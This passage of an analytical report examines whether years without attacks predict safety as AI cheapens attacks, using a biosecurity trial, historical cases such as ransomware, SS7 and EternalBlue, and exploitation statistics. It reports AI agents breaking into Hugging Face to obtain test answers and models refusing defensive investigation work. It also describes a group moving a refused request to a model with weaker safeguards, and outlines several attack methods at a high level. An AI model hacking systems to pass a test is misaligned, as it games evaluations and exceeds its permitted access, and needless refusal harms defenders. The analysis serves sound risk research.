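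Four people (5.2%) completed all the core tasks with AI, compared with five (6.6%) without it. The result surprised many experts, according to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models. Before the trial, OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of virologists on questions about solving problems in their own specialities.

A standard calculation from these counts gives a 95% range for the effect of AI from a fall of about 10 percentage points to a rise of about 7. The 10-point rise in Righetti's scenario lies outside that range, so the models of mid-2025 probably did not have an effect that large. Righetti also co-authored the trial, which used somewhat different tasks and participants from those in the scenario. A smaller benefit is quite possible. Active Site, which ran the trial, reports in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, that the AI group did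 better on 16 of 17 smaller parts of the work.

Later evidence makes less convincing the common reading that novices lack *tacit knowledge*, the practical skill people get from hands-on work. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. In one task, 12 people in the AI group succeeded. Only 29 had used a combination of materials and method that could have worked, rather than the 56 who had seemed to make the right choices beforehand.

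The success rate for the practical part of that task could therefore have been as high as 41%, compared with 21% based on the earlier count. The other 27 might well have done worse than those 29 even with the right choices. Still, the models had often given bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the same mistakes.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that laboratory inexperience is a weak safeguard, because the simplest kinds of misuse require only basic skills. Olvera's experts see a lack of laboratory skill as a much bigger obstacle.

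A similar trial with current models would be the best way to settle this, but in November 2026 Rodriguez and colleagues still described such trials as future work. The newest tests mostly happen on computers. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one that measures how much of a simulated laboratory project, using harmless organisms, GPT-6.2 can carry out on its own. A simulation doesn't test whether a novice has the manual skill for laboratory work, so it can't replace the trial.

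Even if AI helped novices a great deal, attacks might not rise in proportion. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* predicted that if a future trial found AI made novices five times as successful, the likelihood of an outbreak caused by people would double. They presumably thought lack of skill was only one of the obstacles to an attack.

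Novices may also be the wrong people to study. Most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer were more worried about people who already have training, such as a resentful virologist. The trial didn't test whether AI might help such a person finish a project that would otherwise have failed.

### Whether human restraint carries over to AI agents

An AI agent can't go to prison, and it has no relatives who might die in an epidemic it starts. A defence that relies on attackers caring about such things may fail against an attacker that doesn't. Airport security failed in a similar way in 2001 because it relied on hijackers wanting to live.

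Most agents work for somebody, though. A person who tells an agent to attack a power company still risks arrest, and a government that uses agents to attack still risks military retaliation. Deterrence should therefore work reasonably well against attacks that use agents, as long as victims can work out who is responsible. Most people also don't want to cause a blackout, and giving them an agent that could do it won't change that.

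The need for willing helpers may not carry over to attacks using AI agents. If a large attack takes ten specialists, and each has a 10% chance of going to the police on learning what the work is for, the chance that at least one of them does is 65%. Someone who can replace all ten with agents doesn't need anyone else's cooperation, though the agents might refuse or alert somebody.

AI agents may also attack when nobody wants them to. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that in July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face to find the answers to a test. Models that assume attackers seek profit don't include that motive.

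The frequency of this kind of attack depends on how often AI agents work on difficult tasks and how often they treat breaking into something as a way to finish, not on the number of malicious people. If agents broke in once in every ten million runs, a billion runs would produce 100 break-ins. The record of human attacks provides no estimate of that rate, because people seldom hack a company to pass a test.

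The same reasoning gives less reason to expect an agent to start an epidemic. Other people's data, passwords and computers are useful for many tasks, while a blackout or a disease is useful for very few. An agent might still cause serious damage by accident, or because a system was blocking its task. But human restraint is probably a worse guide to whether agents will break into computers than to whether they will deliberately cause mass destruction.

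#### Training agents to refuse

Developers can train agents to refuse harmful requests, which could replace some of the restraint that disappears when skill becomes easy to acquire. In the example where AI made a million people able to attack, if safeguards stopped 99% of them, 10,000 able people would remain and the expected number of attackers would fall from 10 to 0.1.

This is too optimistic if would-be attackers try harder than other people to get around the safeguards. If safeguards stopped 99% of ordinary users but only half of those determined to attack, the expected number would still be five.

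Refusals also work only if the attacker has no other capable model to turn to. Anthropic (2026) describes misuse of its Claude models that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons (Gounder, 2026). When Claude refused one group's request, the group sent it to another company's model with weaker safeguards. Anthropic did not say whether that model answered.

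Those cases also show how hard it is to judge someone's motive from a request. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that it was impossible to determine what connection, if any, the research had to a weapons programme. All of the research concerned current threats to public health, which scientists have good reasons to study. Some of the researchers had disguised their locations. They may have wanted secrecy, or they may have wanted the best tool available and lived in a country where Anthropic didn't offer Claude.

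A model that refuses too readily hinders defenders. According to Forlini, Anthropic's models refused to do much of the work of investigating the Hugging Face intrusion, so Hugging Face's staff switched to an open model from Z.ai.

Refusing harmful requests is also a different skill from avoiding harmful methods when carrying out harmless ones. An agent could turn down every user who asks for help with a crime and still break into a server to get a file it needs. Developers can train against that too, but they would have to make it extremely rare. Cutting the rate in the earlier example from one run in ten million to one in 100 million would still leave ten break-ins in every billion runs.

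## Weaknesses left alone for years and then exploited

Attackers sometimes leave a weakness alone for years and then exploit it on a large scale. In each of the five cases below, the weakness hardly changed, but attackers had a new way to collect money, new knowledge or a new goal.

### Ransomware

In 1989 somebody distributed a program that told people about their risk of catching AIDS. After 90 restarts it scrambled only the names of files and folders on the user's hard drive, then demanded a licence fee for the key. Slides from Bern University of Applied Sciences show that victims were supposed to send payment to a post office box in Panama. The program contained the key, so an expert could extract it and undo the damage.

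Young and Yung (1996), in *Cryptovirology*, worked out how an extortionist could avoid that mistake. They used public-key cryptography, in which anyone with the public key can lock data but only the holder of a matching private key can unlock it:

1. The attacker creates both keys and puts only the public one in a virus.
2. On each computer, the virus makes a random key and encrypts the files with it. It then encrypts the random key with the public key and erases the original.
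3. The victim sends the attacker a payment and the encrypted random key.
4. The attacker unlocks the random key and sends it back.

The private key never leaves the attacker, so studying the virus doesn't help the victim. Every victim has a different random key, so a victim who pays can't help the others. Young and Yung built such a virus and tested it on a Macintosh. They also suggested that an attacker could demand electronic money.

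Criminals made little use of the idea for about 17 years. In a later article also titled *Cryptovirology*, Young and Yung (2017) recall that some people told them the attack was pointless because it gained the attacker no more than deleting the hard drive would. Others were sure no victim would ever pay. A computer virus expert who reviewed their 2004 book found it of "little practical use".

A few criminals tried weaker versions of ransomware in the 2000s. CryptoLocker, which appeared in 2013, combined strong encryption with payment in bitcoin or prepaid vouchers. By 2017 ransomware was bringing in an estimated $1 billion a year, and a Hollywood hospital had paid $17,000 in bitcoin to get its systems back.

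Easier payment is probably the main reason for the growth. Police can watch a post office box, but an extortionist can receive bitcoin from anywhere without giving a name. But other things had also changed since 1995, when the typical home computer was online only some of the time and many people had never heard of the internet. Young and Yung also describe a spiral in which attacks led to news coverage and the coverage attracted more criminals, so some of the growth may have come from criminals learning that victims do pay.

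If the main obstacle was payment, an AI agent that could write the virus for nothing would have made little difference in 1996.

### Kia and Hyundai cars

An engine immobiliser stops a car from starting unless the key contains the right electronic code. In the US, immobilisers were standard on only 26% of Hyundai and Kia's 2015 vehicle series, compared with 96% for all other makes, according to the Highway Loss Data Institute's *Hyundai and Kia theft losses* (2021). The institute, a non-profit that analyses insurance claims, had published evidence since 1996 that immobilisers reduce theft, and had found in 2013 that thieves sometimes targeted older Hondas without them. Anyone who followed the subject could have known that the Hyundais and Kias were easier to steal.

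The Highway Loss Data Institute's *Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses* (2025) shows that theft claims for the two makes were still close to the national average in 2019, even though the affected cars go back to the 2011 model year. An insurer looking at those figures might have concluded that the missing immobilisers didn't matter much.

Then thieves found a quick way to start the cars without a key, and a group of young people known as the Kia Boys showed it in viral videos. In Wisconsin, theft claims per insured car were about 33 times as high in the first half of 2021 as in the first half of 2019. In Colorado they were almost 16 times as high, while in all other states combined they rose by only 35%. The cars were much the same everywhere, so the difference must have come mainly from the thieves. In Minneapolis and St Paul, thefts of the two makes rose from 384 in 2021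 to 3,293 in 2022 (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison leads multistate settlement with Hyundai and Kia*, 2025).

The institute considered whether the pandemic and its economic effects could explain the rise. They probably contributed, but the pandemic affected owners of other makes too, and by early 2021 claims for Hyundais and Kias were almost 80% higher than for those makes.

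People learned a method from the videos, which may also have given them a reason to use it. The Attorney General's Office says the videos started a trend of stealing cars for social status. Someone who steals a car to show off doesn't need to find a buyer for it. We can't tell how much of the rise in thefts came from the new knowledge and how much from the new motive.

Theft claims for the most vulnerable cars fell by about 70% between mid-2023 and December 2024. Cars with the companies' software update had 46% fewer theft claims than cars without it. But thefts of cars without the update also fell, perhaps because thieves had lost interest or couldn't tell which cars had it. Vandalism claims were 50% higher for updated cars, possibly because thieves broke in before discovering that the car wouldn't start. In December 2025 the companies agreed to offer a free metal part that protects the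 ignition, which they estimated could cost them more than $500 million.

### SS7 and stolen login codes

Phone companies use a system called SS7 to route calls and texts between their networks. SS7 doesn't check who sent a message, because its designers in the 1980s expected its only users to be a few large or state-controlled companies that trusted each other. *Locating Mobile Phones using SS7* (Engel, 2008), presented at a hacker conference in December 2008, explained how to use the system to find someone's phone. By September 2014, companies were selling this ability to governments (Schneier, 2014, *Tracking People From their Cell Phones with an SS7 Vulnerability*).

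Engel's *SS7*, presented at the same conference in December 2014, also described how to steal from a bank customer. Many banks sent customers a code by text message to confirm a transfer. An attacker who already had the customer's password could tell the customer's phone company that the phone had joined a foreign network. The company would then send the customer's texts there, including the bank's code, which the attacker could use to approve a transfer. Engel reported that access to SS7 cost a few hundred euros a month.

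The first thefts of this kind to become public happened in Germany in January 2017, about two years later. The phone company O2 Telefónica confirmed that the attackers had used a foreign operator's network, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers exploited SS7 flaws to empty Germans’ bank accounts*. Karsten Nohl, a researcher who had demonstrated the same flaws, said "I'm just surprised that online bank thieves took so long", quoted in Motherboard's *We Were Warned About Flaws in the Mobile Data Backbone for Years* (2017).

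Motherboard had recently told general readers that codes sent by text were probably good enough for them, because it assumed that few hackers outside governments were using SS7. After the German thefts, it called that advice out of date.

The advice may still have been reasonable for most people. Motherboard's *Criminals Are Tapping into the Phone Network Backbone to Empty Bank Accounts* later reported that customers of Metro Bank in the UK were among the victims, and that such attacks were more common than people had thought. But they were still relatively rare and highly targeted. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre told Motherboard that codes sent by text were much better than no second check.

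It isn't clear why thieves waited. Access was fairly cheap, although prices varied, and a reporter posing as a customer in 2017 was offered it for about $10,000. Thieves could get the codes in other ways, such as persuading a phone company to move the victim's number to a new SIM card. If those ways worked well enough, thieves had little reason to learn about SS7, just as criminals with easier ways to use stolen bank cards had little reason to try a harder one.

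The record had always included attacks used for surveillance. By 2014, one German phone company had noticed attacks on its network. When it blocked messages that should never come from outside, attack traffic fell by more than 80%, though some of that traffic had come from misconfigured networks or from businesses, such as a shipping company tracking its own vehicles.

*Bad Connection* (Miller and Lange, 2026) describes two more recent surveillance campaigns that tracked people through SS7 and its successor. Past records showed that attackers had reused the same network identities for years. Such attacks rarely become public because they travel over private networks that few outside researchers can observe.

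### EternalBlue

The US National Security Agency used EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in Windows, for more than five years, according to The Next Web's *NSA knew about the vulnerability exploited by NotPetya for over 5 years* (2017). SC Magazine's *Global outcry following NSA's handling of hacking tool which led to WannaCry* reports that some of the agency's staff thought the flaw was so dangerous that the agency should tell Microsoft. Schneier's *Why the NSA Makes Us More Vulnerable to Cyberattacks* points out that many American national security and infrastructure systems had the same flaw.

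The agency warned Microsoft only after learning that a group called the Shadow Brokers had stolen the exploit. According to an article carried by Malware News, Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, the Shadow Brokers published the exploit a month later, and attackers used a modified version in a worldwide attack a month after that. The attack used WannaCry, ransomware that spread from one computer to another by itself. Estimates of how many computers it infected range from 200,000 to more than 300,000.

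In June the same flaw helped to spread NotPetya, the $10 billion attack, which the White House blamed on the Russian military.

Nobody noticed the attacks made with EternalBlue before 2017, so the public knew of none. Other attackers apparently didn't know about the flaw. When the finished exploit leaked that year, they no longer needed the skill to find the flaw or work out how to use it. AI agents could give attackers much the same advantage without a leak. However, a patch had been available for two months when WannaCry used the exploit to spread, and anyone who had installed it was safe from EternalBlue.

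### Suicide hijacking

Hijackers had been taking over airliners regularly since the 1960s. Most of them wanted money, the release of prisoners or a flight to another country, so the passengers would probably survive if the plane landed. US airlines therefore trained their crews to cooperate. This policy made it fairly easy for a few people with knives to take over a plane, which they could then crash into a building if they could steer it.

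People had thought of using airliners as weapons before the September 11 attacks. In 1974 Samuel Byck tried to hijack an airliner and fly it into the White House, but he never got the plane off the ground. In 1994 hijackers seized an Air France jet, apparently planning to destroy it over Paris, and French commandos stopped them in Marseille. According to the 9/11 Commission, the US aviation regulator mentioned suicide hijacking in a presentation to airlines, but said there was no indication that any group was considering it.

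On 11 September 2001, 19 hijackers took over four planes and killed almost 3,000 people. They needed money, planning and flying lessons, but no new technology. The policy on hijackings had not accounted for hijackers who intended to die.

Passengers on the fourth plane hijacked on September 11, 2001 learned by phone what had happened to the others and fought back, and the plane crashed in a field. Cooperating had stopped making sense once people knew what the hijackers wanted. Airlines later fitted stronger cockpit doors, and no hijackers have repeated the attack. The clean record before that day ended with one enormous attack, without a gradual increase that could have served as a warning.

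### Which premise was false

The table lists the premise that seems to have been false while each weakness was going unused.

| Case | How long it was left alone | What changed | False premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware | About 17 years after the 1996 analysis | Attackers could collect payment easily | 2: attacking would have paid |
| Kia and Hyundai | About ten years after the first affected cars | Videos taught a method and made theft fashionable | 1: attackers knew, and 3: they were willing |
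| SS7, bank theft | About two years after Engel described it | Unclear | Probably 2: attacking would have paid |
| EternalBlue | More than five years, except by the agency | The exploit leaked | 4: attacks were visible. For other attackers, 1: they knew |
| Suicide hijacking | About 30 years, apart from failed attempts | Hijackers were willing to die | 3: attackers were willing |

Some of these entries are a matter of judgement. For example, thieves may have ignored SS7 because they hadn't heard of it, in which case premise 1 was false. But in all five cases, the attack was technically feasible despite the years without known attacks.

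AI agents would have affected these five cases differently. An agent could have found the flaw that EternalBlue used, or explained to a teenager how to start a Kia without the key, but it couldn't have made hijackers willing to die.

### Changes in what attackers target

Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, thinks this kind of surprise is common. In *The Importance of Understanding Attacker Target Selection* (CircleID, 2021), he argues that for almost 30 years attackers have been better than defenders at choosing targets.

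In 1994 attackers were installing *sniffers*, programs that record network traffic, to collect passwords. Every security expert knew this was possible, but the attackers realised they would collect far more passwords from the main links of internet providers than from an ordinary organisation's network. In 2003, with the Sobig.f virus, people began using viruses to send spam. Defenders had known that hacked computers could make money, but few realised in time that criminals had started using them for this.

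A few years later, attackers went after companies that process card payments, most famously Heartland Payment Systems. Many people didn't know such companies existed, because they assumed banks handled the payments themselves. More recently, attackers broke into SolarWinds and Kaseya, whose software runs inside thousands of other organisations. Breaking into one supplier gave them access to many of its customers.

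In Bellovin's examples, defenders mostly understood the techniques but misjudged which targets were valuable. As Bellovin puts it, "we're not always assessing value in the same way as the attackers do".

An analyst who explains a lack of attacks by arguing that they weren't worthwhile has to estimate what an attacker could gain, and may leave out a use for the target that nobody has thought of yet. Before criminals used hacked home computers to send spam, an analyst might have valued such a computer by the files on it and concluded that it wasn't worth attacking.

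Bellovin chose these examples because attackers had surprised defenders, so the examples don't include targets that defenders protected in time, or attackers who picked a target and made nothing from it. They are good evidence that defenders sometimes overlook valuable targets, but we can't use them to estimate how often this happens.

### Weaknesses that have stayed unused

Each of the five cases is famous for the attacks that ended its years without any, so together they show that a clean record can end, and how, but not how often. To estimate how often, we would also need to count the weaknesses that have been public for years and that attackers still haven't used, such as Rowhammer and Spectre.

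Rowhammer is a weakness in computer memory chips, which store data as electric charges in rows of cells. Reading one row repeatedly can change the data in the rows next to it. In 2014 Yoongu Kim and colleagues found the problem in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested. The next year, researchers at Google used Rowhammer to take full control of a Linux computer.

Spectre, announced in January 2018, affects almost all modern processors. To save time, a processor predicts which instructions will come next and starts running them early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results but leaves traces in the *cache*, a small store of recently used data. An attacker can cause wrong predictions that involve secret data, then work out the data by measuring how long the processor takes to read from memory.

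Both weaknesses still exist in some form. In September 2025, researchers from ETH Zurich and Google published a Rowhammer attack that worked on all 15 of the newer DDR5 memory modules they tested. That month, ETH Zurich researchers also described a Spectre attack that let a cloud customer's virtual machine read secrets from the software running it. Yet there is little or no known criminal use of Rowhammer after 12 years, or of Spectre after almost nine.

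Criminals have probably left Rowhammer and Spectre alone because they have easier options. To use either weakness, an attacker usually has to be running code on the victim's computer already, for example through a malicious program or web page. An attacker who can do that can often steal saved passwords or use an ordinary software flaw instead. Rowhammer also depends on the particular memory chips, and Spectre attacks are often slow and sensitive to other activity on the computer. Ignorance can't explain the lack of attacks, because both weaknesses are famous and researchers have published code that demonstrates them. A working Spectre exploit from a commercial security-testing tool also leaked in 2021.

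Defenders have also made both attacks harder. Browser makers made websites' time measurements less precise and separated sites from one another in memory. Processor and operating system makers released fixes, some of which slowed computers down. The lack of attacks on protected computers is therefore partly due to people taking the weakness seriously.

Some attacks may also have gone unnoticed. Spectre leaves no traces in ordinary logs, and an intelligence agency that used it against a cloud company would have no reason to say so. The lack of observed attacks is better evidence about criminals, who would probably have sold the method to each other if it were useful.

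AI agents might be good at the tedious work of adapting Rowhammer and Spectre attacks to particular hardware. But they also make ordinary software flaws easier to find, so an attacker who already has access to a computer may still have no reason to use Rowhammer or Spectre. These attacks could become more attractive if defenders fixed most of the weaknesses that are easier to exploit.

We can't get the rate of exploitation by comparing these two weaknesses with the five that attackers eventually used, because someone else could easily pick 20 unused weaknesses, or five more that ended in disaster. To estimate the rate, we need a list of weaknesses chosen without regard to whether attackers used them.

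### How old flaws are at first exploitation

For ordinary software flaws, there is better data. The security company VulnCheck keeps a list of publicly catalogued flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. It added 495 in the first half of 2026, and VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) shows how long each had been public before the first evidence of exploitation:

| Time since publication | Flaws | Share |
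|---|---|---|
| None: exploited on or before publication | 116 | 23% |
| 1–31 days | 75 | 15% |
| 32–365 days | 156 | 32% |
| 1–2 years | 56 | 11% |
| 2–4 years | 37 | 7% |
| More than 4 years | 55 | 11% |

The median was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. But 148 of the flaws, or 30%, had been public for more than a year without any known exploitation. So even among flaws that attackers eventually exploit, a year without known exploitation after publication is fairly common.

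As in other catalogues of exploited flaws, the dates may be later than the first attacks, so some of the long delays are probably shorter than they look. However, researchers used to publish far fewer flaws per year, so attackers had fewer old flaws to start using in 2026. This makes long delays look rarer than they would if we followed one year's flaws over time.

The table includes only flaws that attackers did use. Most published flaws have no known exploitation at all. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck added 1.4 flaws to its list for every 100 newly published, down from a peak of 2.7 in the second half of 2023. (The newly exploited flaws include old ones, so this isn't exactly the share of new flaws that attackers will use.)

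We can use these figures to estimate how much a clean record should reassure someone about a published flaw. Suppose that attackers eventually exploit 2% of published flaws, and that 11% of those go more than four years before the first known attack. The probability that a flaw will still be exploited after four clean years is then:

0.02 × 0.11 / (0.02 × 0.11 + 0.98) ≈ 0.2%

The four years without known exploitation have cut the probability by a factor of about nine. A direct count also gives a low rate. By the start of 2022, the public catalogue contained more than 150,000 flaws. Only 55 flaws more than four years old had their first known exploitation in the first half of 2026, fewer than one in 2,700.

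For a typical published flaw, several years without a known attack are good evidence that attackers won't use it soon, if they keep choosing flaws as they have in the past. Many old flaws are in software that hardly anyone still runs, and making exploits easier to develop won't make those flaws worth attacking. But others may be in systems that are still common and that nobody has bothered to attack. We can't tell from the average which kind a particular flaw is.

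The figures are much less useful for weaknesses such as SS7 or cooperative airline crews, because a third of the flaws on VulnCheck's list for those six months were in systems for managing websites. The figures also count time from the day a flaw became public, so they leave out any secret use before then. By this measure, the flaw EternalBlue exploited was about two months old when WannaCry spread, although the National Security Agency had been using it for more than five years.

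## Whether attacks have increased as AI made them cheaper

If people left weaknesses alone mainly because attacking them took too much money or expertise, AI that reduces both should now be leading to attacks on weaknesses with no recorded attacks. In a first test of this prediction, attack records from 2026 show more exploitation than before, but researchers disagree about how much more, and the increase is smaller than the increase in known flaws.

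### The flaws that AI found

VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery, or 1.3%. For all software in the first half of 2026, it recorded a similar rate of 1.4 exploited flaws per 100 newly published. Patrick Garrity, who wrote the report, concluded that attackers are no more likely to exploit AI-found flaws than others, and that AI discovery had been "overhyped relative to the evidence available today".

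With only 14 cases, the true rate could reasonably be anywhere from 0.7% to 2.2%. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because the 1.4 per 100 includes old flaws. Excluding flaws that had been public for more than a year lowers it to about 1.0 per 100. So if most of the AI-found flaws were recent, attackers may have used them slightly more often than other recent flaws.

One possible reason is that AI-found flaws are more useful to attackers. Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*, reports that half of the flaws Google thought AI had probably found would let an attacker remotely run programs on the victim's machine, compared with 26% of other flaws. Google thinks this is largely because researchers direct their agents at critical systems.

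Attackers are known to have exploited one of the 23,019 findings Anthropic reported from Project Glasswing, its programme for finding flaws with Mythos Preview. Only 126 of the findings had become entries in the public catalogue, so attackers couldn't have read about the rest there. Measured against those 126 rather than the full total, the exploitation rate is 0.8%, and with a single case the true rate could be as high as about 4%.

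A bigger problem with using any of these figures to test the argument about cost is that they measure how often attackers exploit flaws that researchers found with AI and then announced. The 1,061 flaws don't include those that criminals found with AI and kept secret, or those that people found and criminals used AI to write exploits for. Cheaper AI should lead to more of both, so the total number of exploited flaws is a better test.

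### The number of exploited flaws

VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) counted 495 newly exploited flaws, 10% more than in the previous six months, while the number of published flaws rose by 45%. It puts the ratio of newly exploited to newly published flaws a year earlier at 1.9%. If that ratio had held, attackers would have started using about 670 flaws instead of 495. Roughly 200 flaws were known to be exploited within 31 days of publication, compared with 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025.

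Rapid7 (2026), a security company, found something similar for the second quarter. The number of new flaws rated high or critical doubled in a year, from 4,268 to 8,539, but the number of newly exploited flaws held roughly steady at 40.

A falling share doesn't mean people are safer, though. If software companies use AI to find and publish thousands of minor flaws that no attacker would want, the share falls even if attackers attack as often as before.

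The median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. The share of exploited flaws that attackers were using on or before the day of publication also fell, from 29% to 23%, which by itself would have raised the median. The drop must therefore come from flaws that attackers started using after publication. Attackers may have become faster at building exploits from public information, but the median is weak evidence that they have become much faster, because the number of flaws exploited in the first month hardly changed. The median would also fall if fewer very old flaws turned up on the list.

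#### Later figures from Google

Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (30 September 2026) gives more reason to think attacks have risen. Mascellino reports that, by Google's count, attackers exploited an average of 10.5 flaws a month in 2025 and 18 a month from January to August 2026. Greig (2026), in *Google*, gives the totals as 127 flaws in 2025 and 141 in the first eight months of 2026. An increase this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

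Most of the increase came from flaws that were already public, which rose from about 2.5 a month to about seven. Zero-days rose from eight a month to 11, but the average would have been about nine without August, which had 22. August could be the start of a rise, or just a month in which investigators happened to uncover several attacks.

Google thinks attackers may be using AI to work out from a patch what flaw it fixed. In one case, an AI research agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. Within four days of its disclosure, one group of attackers was exploiting it, and five more groups had joined within a week. Riley (2026) reports in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* that in November Google described an AI system that worked out flaws from patches with no human involved.

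Google's and VulnCheck's counts may both be right. Google's count appears to leave out older flaws that attackers first used in 2026, and it includes July and August. A third of the flaws VulnCheck counted were in systems for managing websites, so a rise in attacks on other software could be hard to see in its total.

### How researchers collect these records

VulnCheck puts a flaw on its list when somebody reports evidence of an attack. In the first half of 2026, 79 organisations were the first to report such evidence for at least one flaw. VulnCheck was first for 37 of the 495 flaws and CISA for 19.

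VulnCheck also runs its own honeypots, which recorded attacks on 61 of the 495 flaws. Only 12 of those 61 were in CISA's catalogue, so someone who relied on that official list would have missed the other 49. The honeypots recorded no attacks on the remaining 434 flaws, which only other organisations reported as attacked.

The totals therefore depend on who is tracking attacks. Garrity links a large rise in exploited flaws from 2024 onwards to companies that had begun to catalogue many more flaws in WordPress plugins. Some of those attacks might have gone uncounted a few years earlier.

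Counts of exploited flaws also can't show whether AI built the exploits. Even the number of flaws that AI found is uncertain, because researchers don't always credit AI, and Google thinks public data undercounts these flaws. To learn how attackers use AI, we have to look at individual cases.

### Cases in which AI played a part

#### The zero-day exploit that Google reported in May

Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 11 May, described the first zero-day exploit that Google believed criminals had developed with AI. The exploit, a short program, bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular open-source tool for managing computers through a web browser, but an attacker still needed a valid username and password.

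The flaw came from an exception that a developer had written into the login rules. Nothing crashes when someone uses such an exception, so a fuzzer is unlikely to find it. Google thinks language models are good at finding this kind of flaw because they can read the code, work out what the developer intended and find where the rules contradict that intention.

Google had "high confidence" that AI had helped both to find the flaw and to build the exploit. The exploit was full of textbook-style explanatory comments and included a severity score that the model had made up. These features are good evidence that AI wrote the exploit, but weaker evidence that AI found the flaw, since a person could have found it and asked a model to write the code.

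The criminals planned to use the exploit against many targets at once. Google told the tool's developers about the flaw and says this may have prevented the attack. Mistakes by the criminals probably also hindered it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026). So this case shows criminals using AI as the cost argument predicts, but it may not have added any victims to the record.

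The same report describes a North Korean group that sent a model thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check whether exploits for them worked. Unmitigated Risk's *The First AI-Built Zero-Day Is Not the Interesting Part* argues that this matters more than the zero-day, because a group that can test thousands of attempts with little effort doesn't need a reliable model. But Google also found that attackers mostly used AI as other people do, for research and troubleshooting. That may save them time without leading to attacks they wouldn't otherwise have made.

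Google recognised the zero-day exploit as AI-written partly because the criminals had left the comments in the code. A more careful group could have deleted them, and investigators might have assumed that a person wrote the exploit. Careless attackers are therefore probably overrepresented among the known cases.

#### The Rejetto file server

Rejetto HFS is a program for sharing files over the web. When someone logs in, it gives their browser a *cookie*, a small piece of data that proves who they are. It signs the cookie with a secret key. Versions 3.0.0 to 3.2.0 made this key with a random number generator that wasn't designed for security, and they sent other numbers from the same generator to anyone who tried to log in. An attacker could collect a few of these numbers, work out the key, forge an administrator's cookie and take over the server.

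The flaw entered public catalogues on 13 July 2026. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-61500* (2026), the entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, outlined the attack and was last changed on 15 July. The security company Horizon3 released the details on 30 September and said it had found the flaw with Mythos as part of Project Glasswing. Intruder's *CVE-2026-61500* (2026) reproduces Horizon3's post. Arghire's *Exploitation Hits Rejetto HFS Vulnerability Discovered by AI* (2026) reported attacks on 5 October. The Hacker News' *Attackers Target Rejetto HFS Flaw That Enables Admin Session Forgery and RCE* (2026) says the attempts followed the publication of a demonstration exploit.

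For 79 days, the flaw had a public description and no known attacks. Attacks then began within five days of the full details being published. A skilled attacker with a good model could probably have built an exploit from the July description. Either nobody tried, perhaps because the program has too few users to be worth attacking, or nobody noticed. This is some evidence that in the summer of 2026 attackers were not yet using AI to turn every published flaw into an exploit.

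None of these accounts mentions the attackers using AI. AI may have led to these attacks anyway, because it found a flaw that researchers then explained publicly. Attacks could increase this way even if no criminal ever used AI.

The case also shows how slowly records catch up. OffSeq (2026), a site that tracks flaws, still listed no evidence of attacks in an entry based on data from 26 November, more than seven weeks after Arghire's report. The entry includes the warning that "a missing step is not evidence of safety". *Rejetto HTTP File Server (HFS)* (Torres, 2026) dates the latest confirmation of exploitation, which is based on CISA's catalogue, to 30 November.

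#### Water systems and a power plant

The attacks on utilities in the summer of 2026 seem to fit the cost argument best. Officials had warned for years about weaknesses in water systems before hackers attacked them with an AI-generated script. Sabin reports that the hackers changed the water pressure in some American towns, and that officials told residents to boil their water as a precaution. Around the same time, hackers shut down a British power plant for four days, which had no effect on the wider supply.

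Experts told Sabin that AI had reduced the time and expertise hackers needed to understand specialised equipment, but had not fundamentally changed how they break into such systems. If a shortage of that expertise had protected water systems, we would expect the protection to end as attacks came to require less expertise.

But the suspected attackers were Iranian, and the attacks came in the year of the Iran war, which gave Iran a stronger motive. Iranian hackers had studied American infrastructure for a long time, and they might have attacked without AI, though more slowly or in fewer towns. The published accounts of the British attack also contain no claim that AI played a part. The case for AI as the cause would be stronger if groups with no new motive had also started to attack the same systems.

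### Why there has not been a larger rise

There are at least four explanations for why attacks haven't risen as much as the fall in costs might suggest. They predict different things:

| Explanation | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| Defenders fix the flaws first | Attacks on well-maintained software fall, and attackers turn to systems whose owners are slow to install patches |
| Criminals already have enough working methods | The number of exploited flaws stays flat even after criminals get better models, until defenders block the older methods |
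| Criminals couldn't get the best models | Attacks rise some months after each large advance, once criminals can get a comparable model |
| Attacks come later or go unseen | Investigators keep adding to the number of attacks known from early 2026 |

Defenders have been fixing many more flaws. Oracle patched 1,449 in its July update, compared with 309 a year earlier, and Microsoft fixed a record 622 that month, according to The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026). Much of the record volume came from companies finding flaws in their own software. Google's finding that most of the growth in exploitation involved flaws with patches is also consistent with this explanation, since a patch protects only those who install it. In April, deSouza predicted in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever* (2026)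 that AI would eventually make software harder to exploit than ever, but that there would be "a critical window of risk" first. But this explanation doesn't apply to the many flaws that AI has found and nobody has fixed yet.

The steady number of flaws exploited within a month is the best evidence that criminals already have enough methods. If a shortage of flaws had been holding them back, a 45% increase in published flaws should have led to more early attacks. This explanation also fits Allodi and colleagues' finding that attackers reuse the same exploits for years. Google's higher count is evidence against a strong version of this view. We can also infer little about spies from it, because they may need a new flaw to get into a well-defended network.

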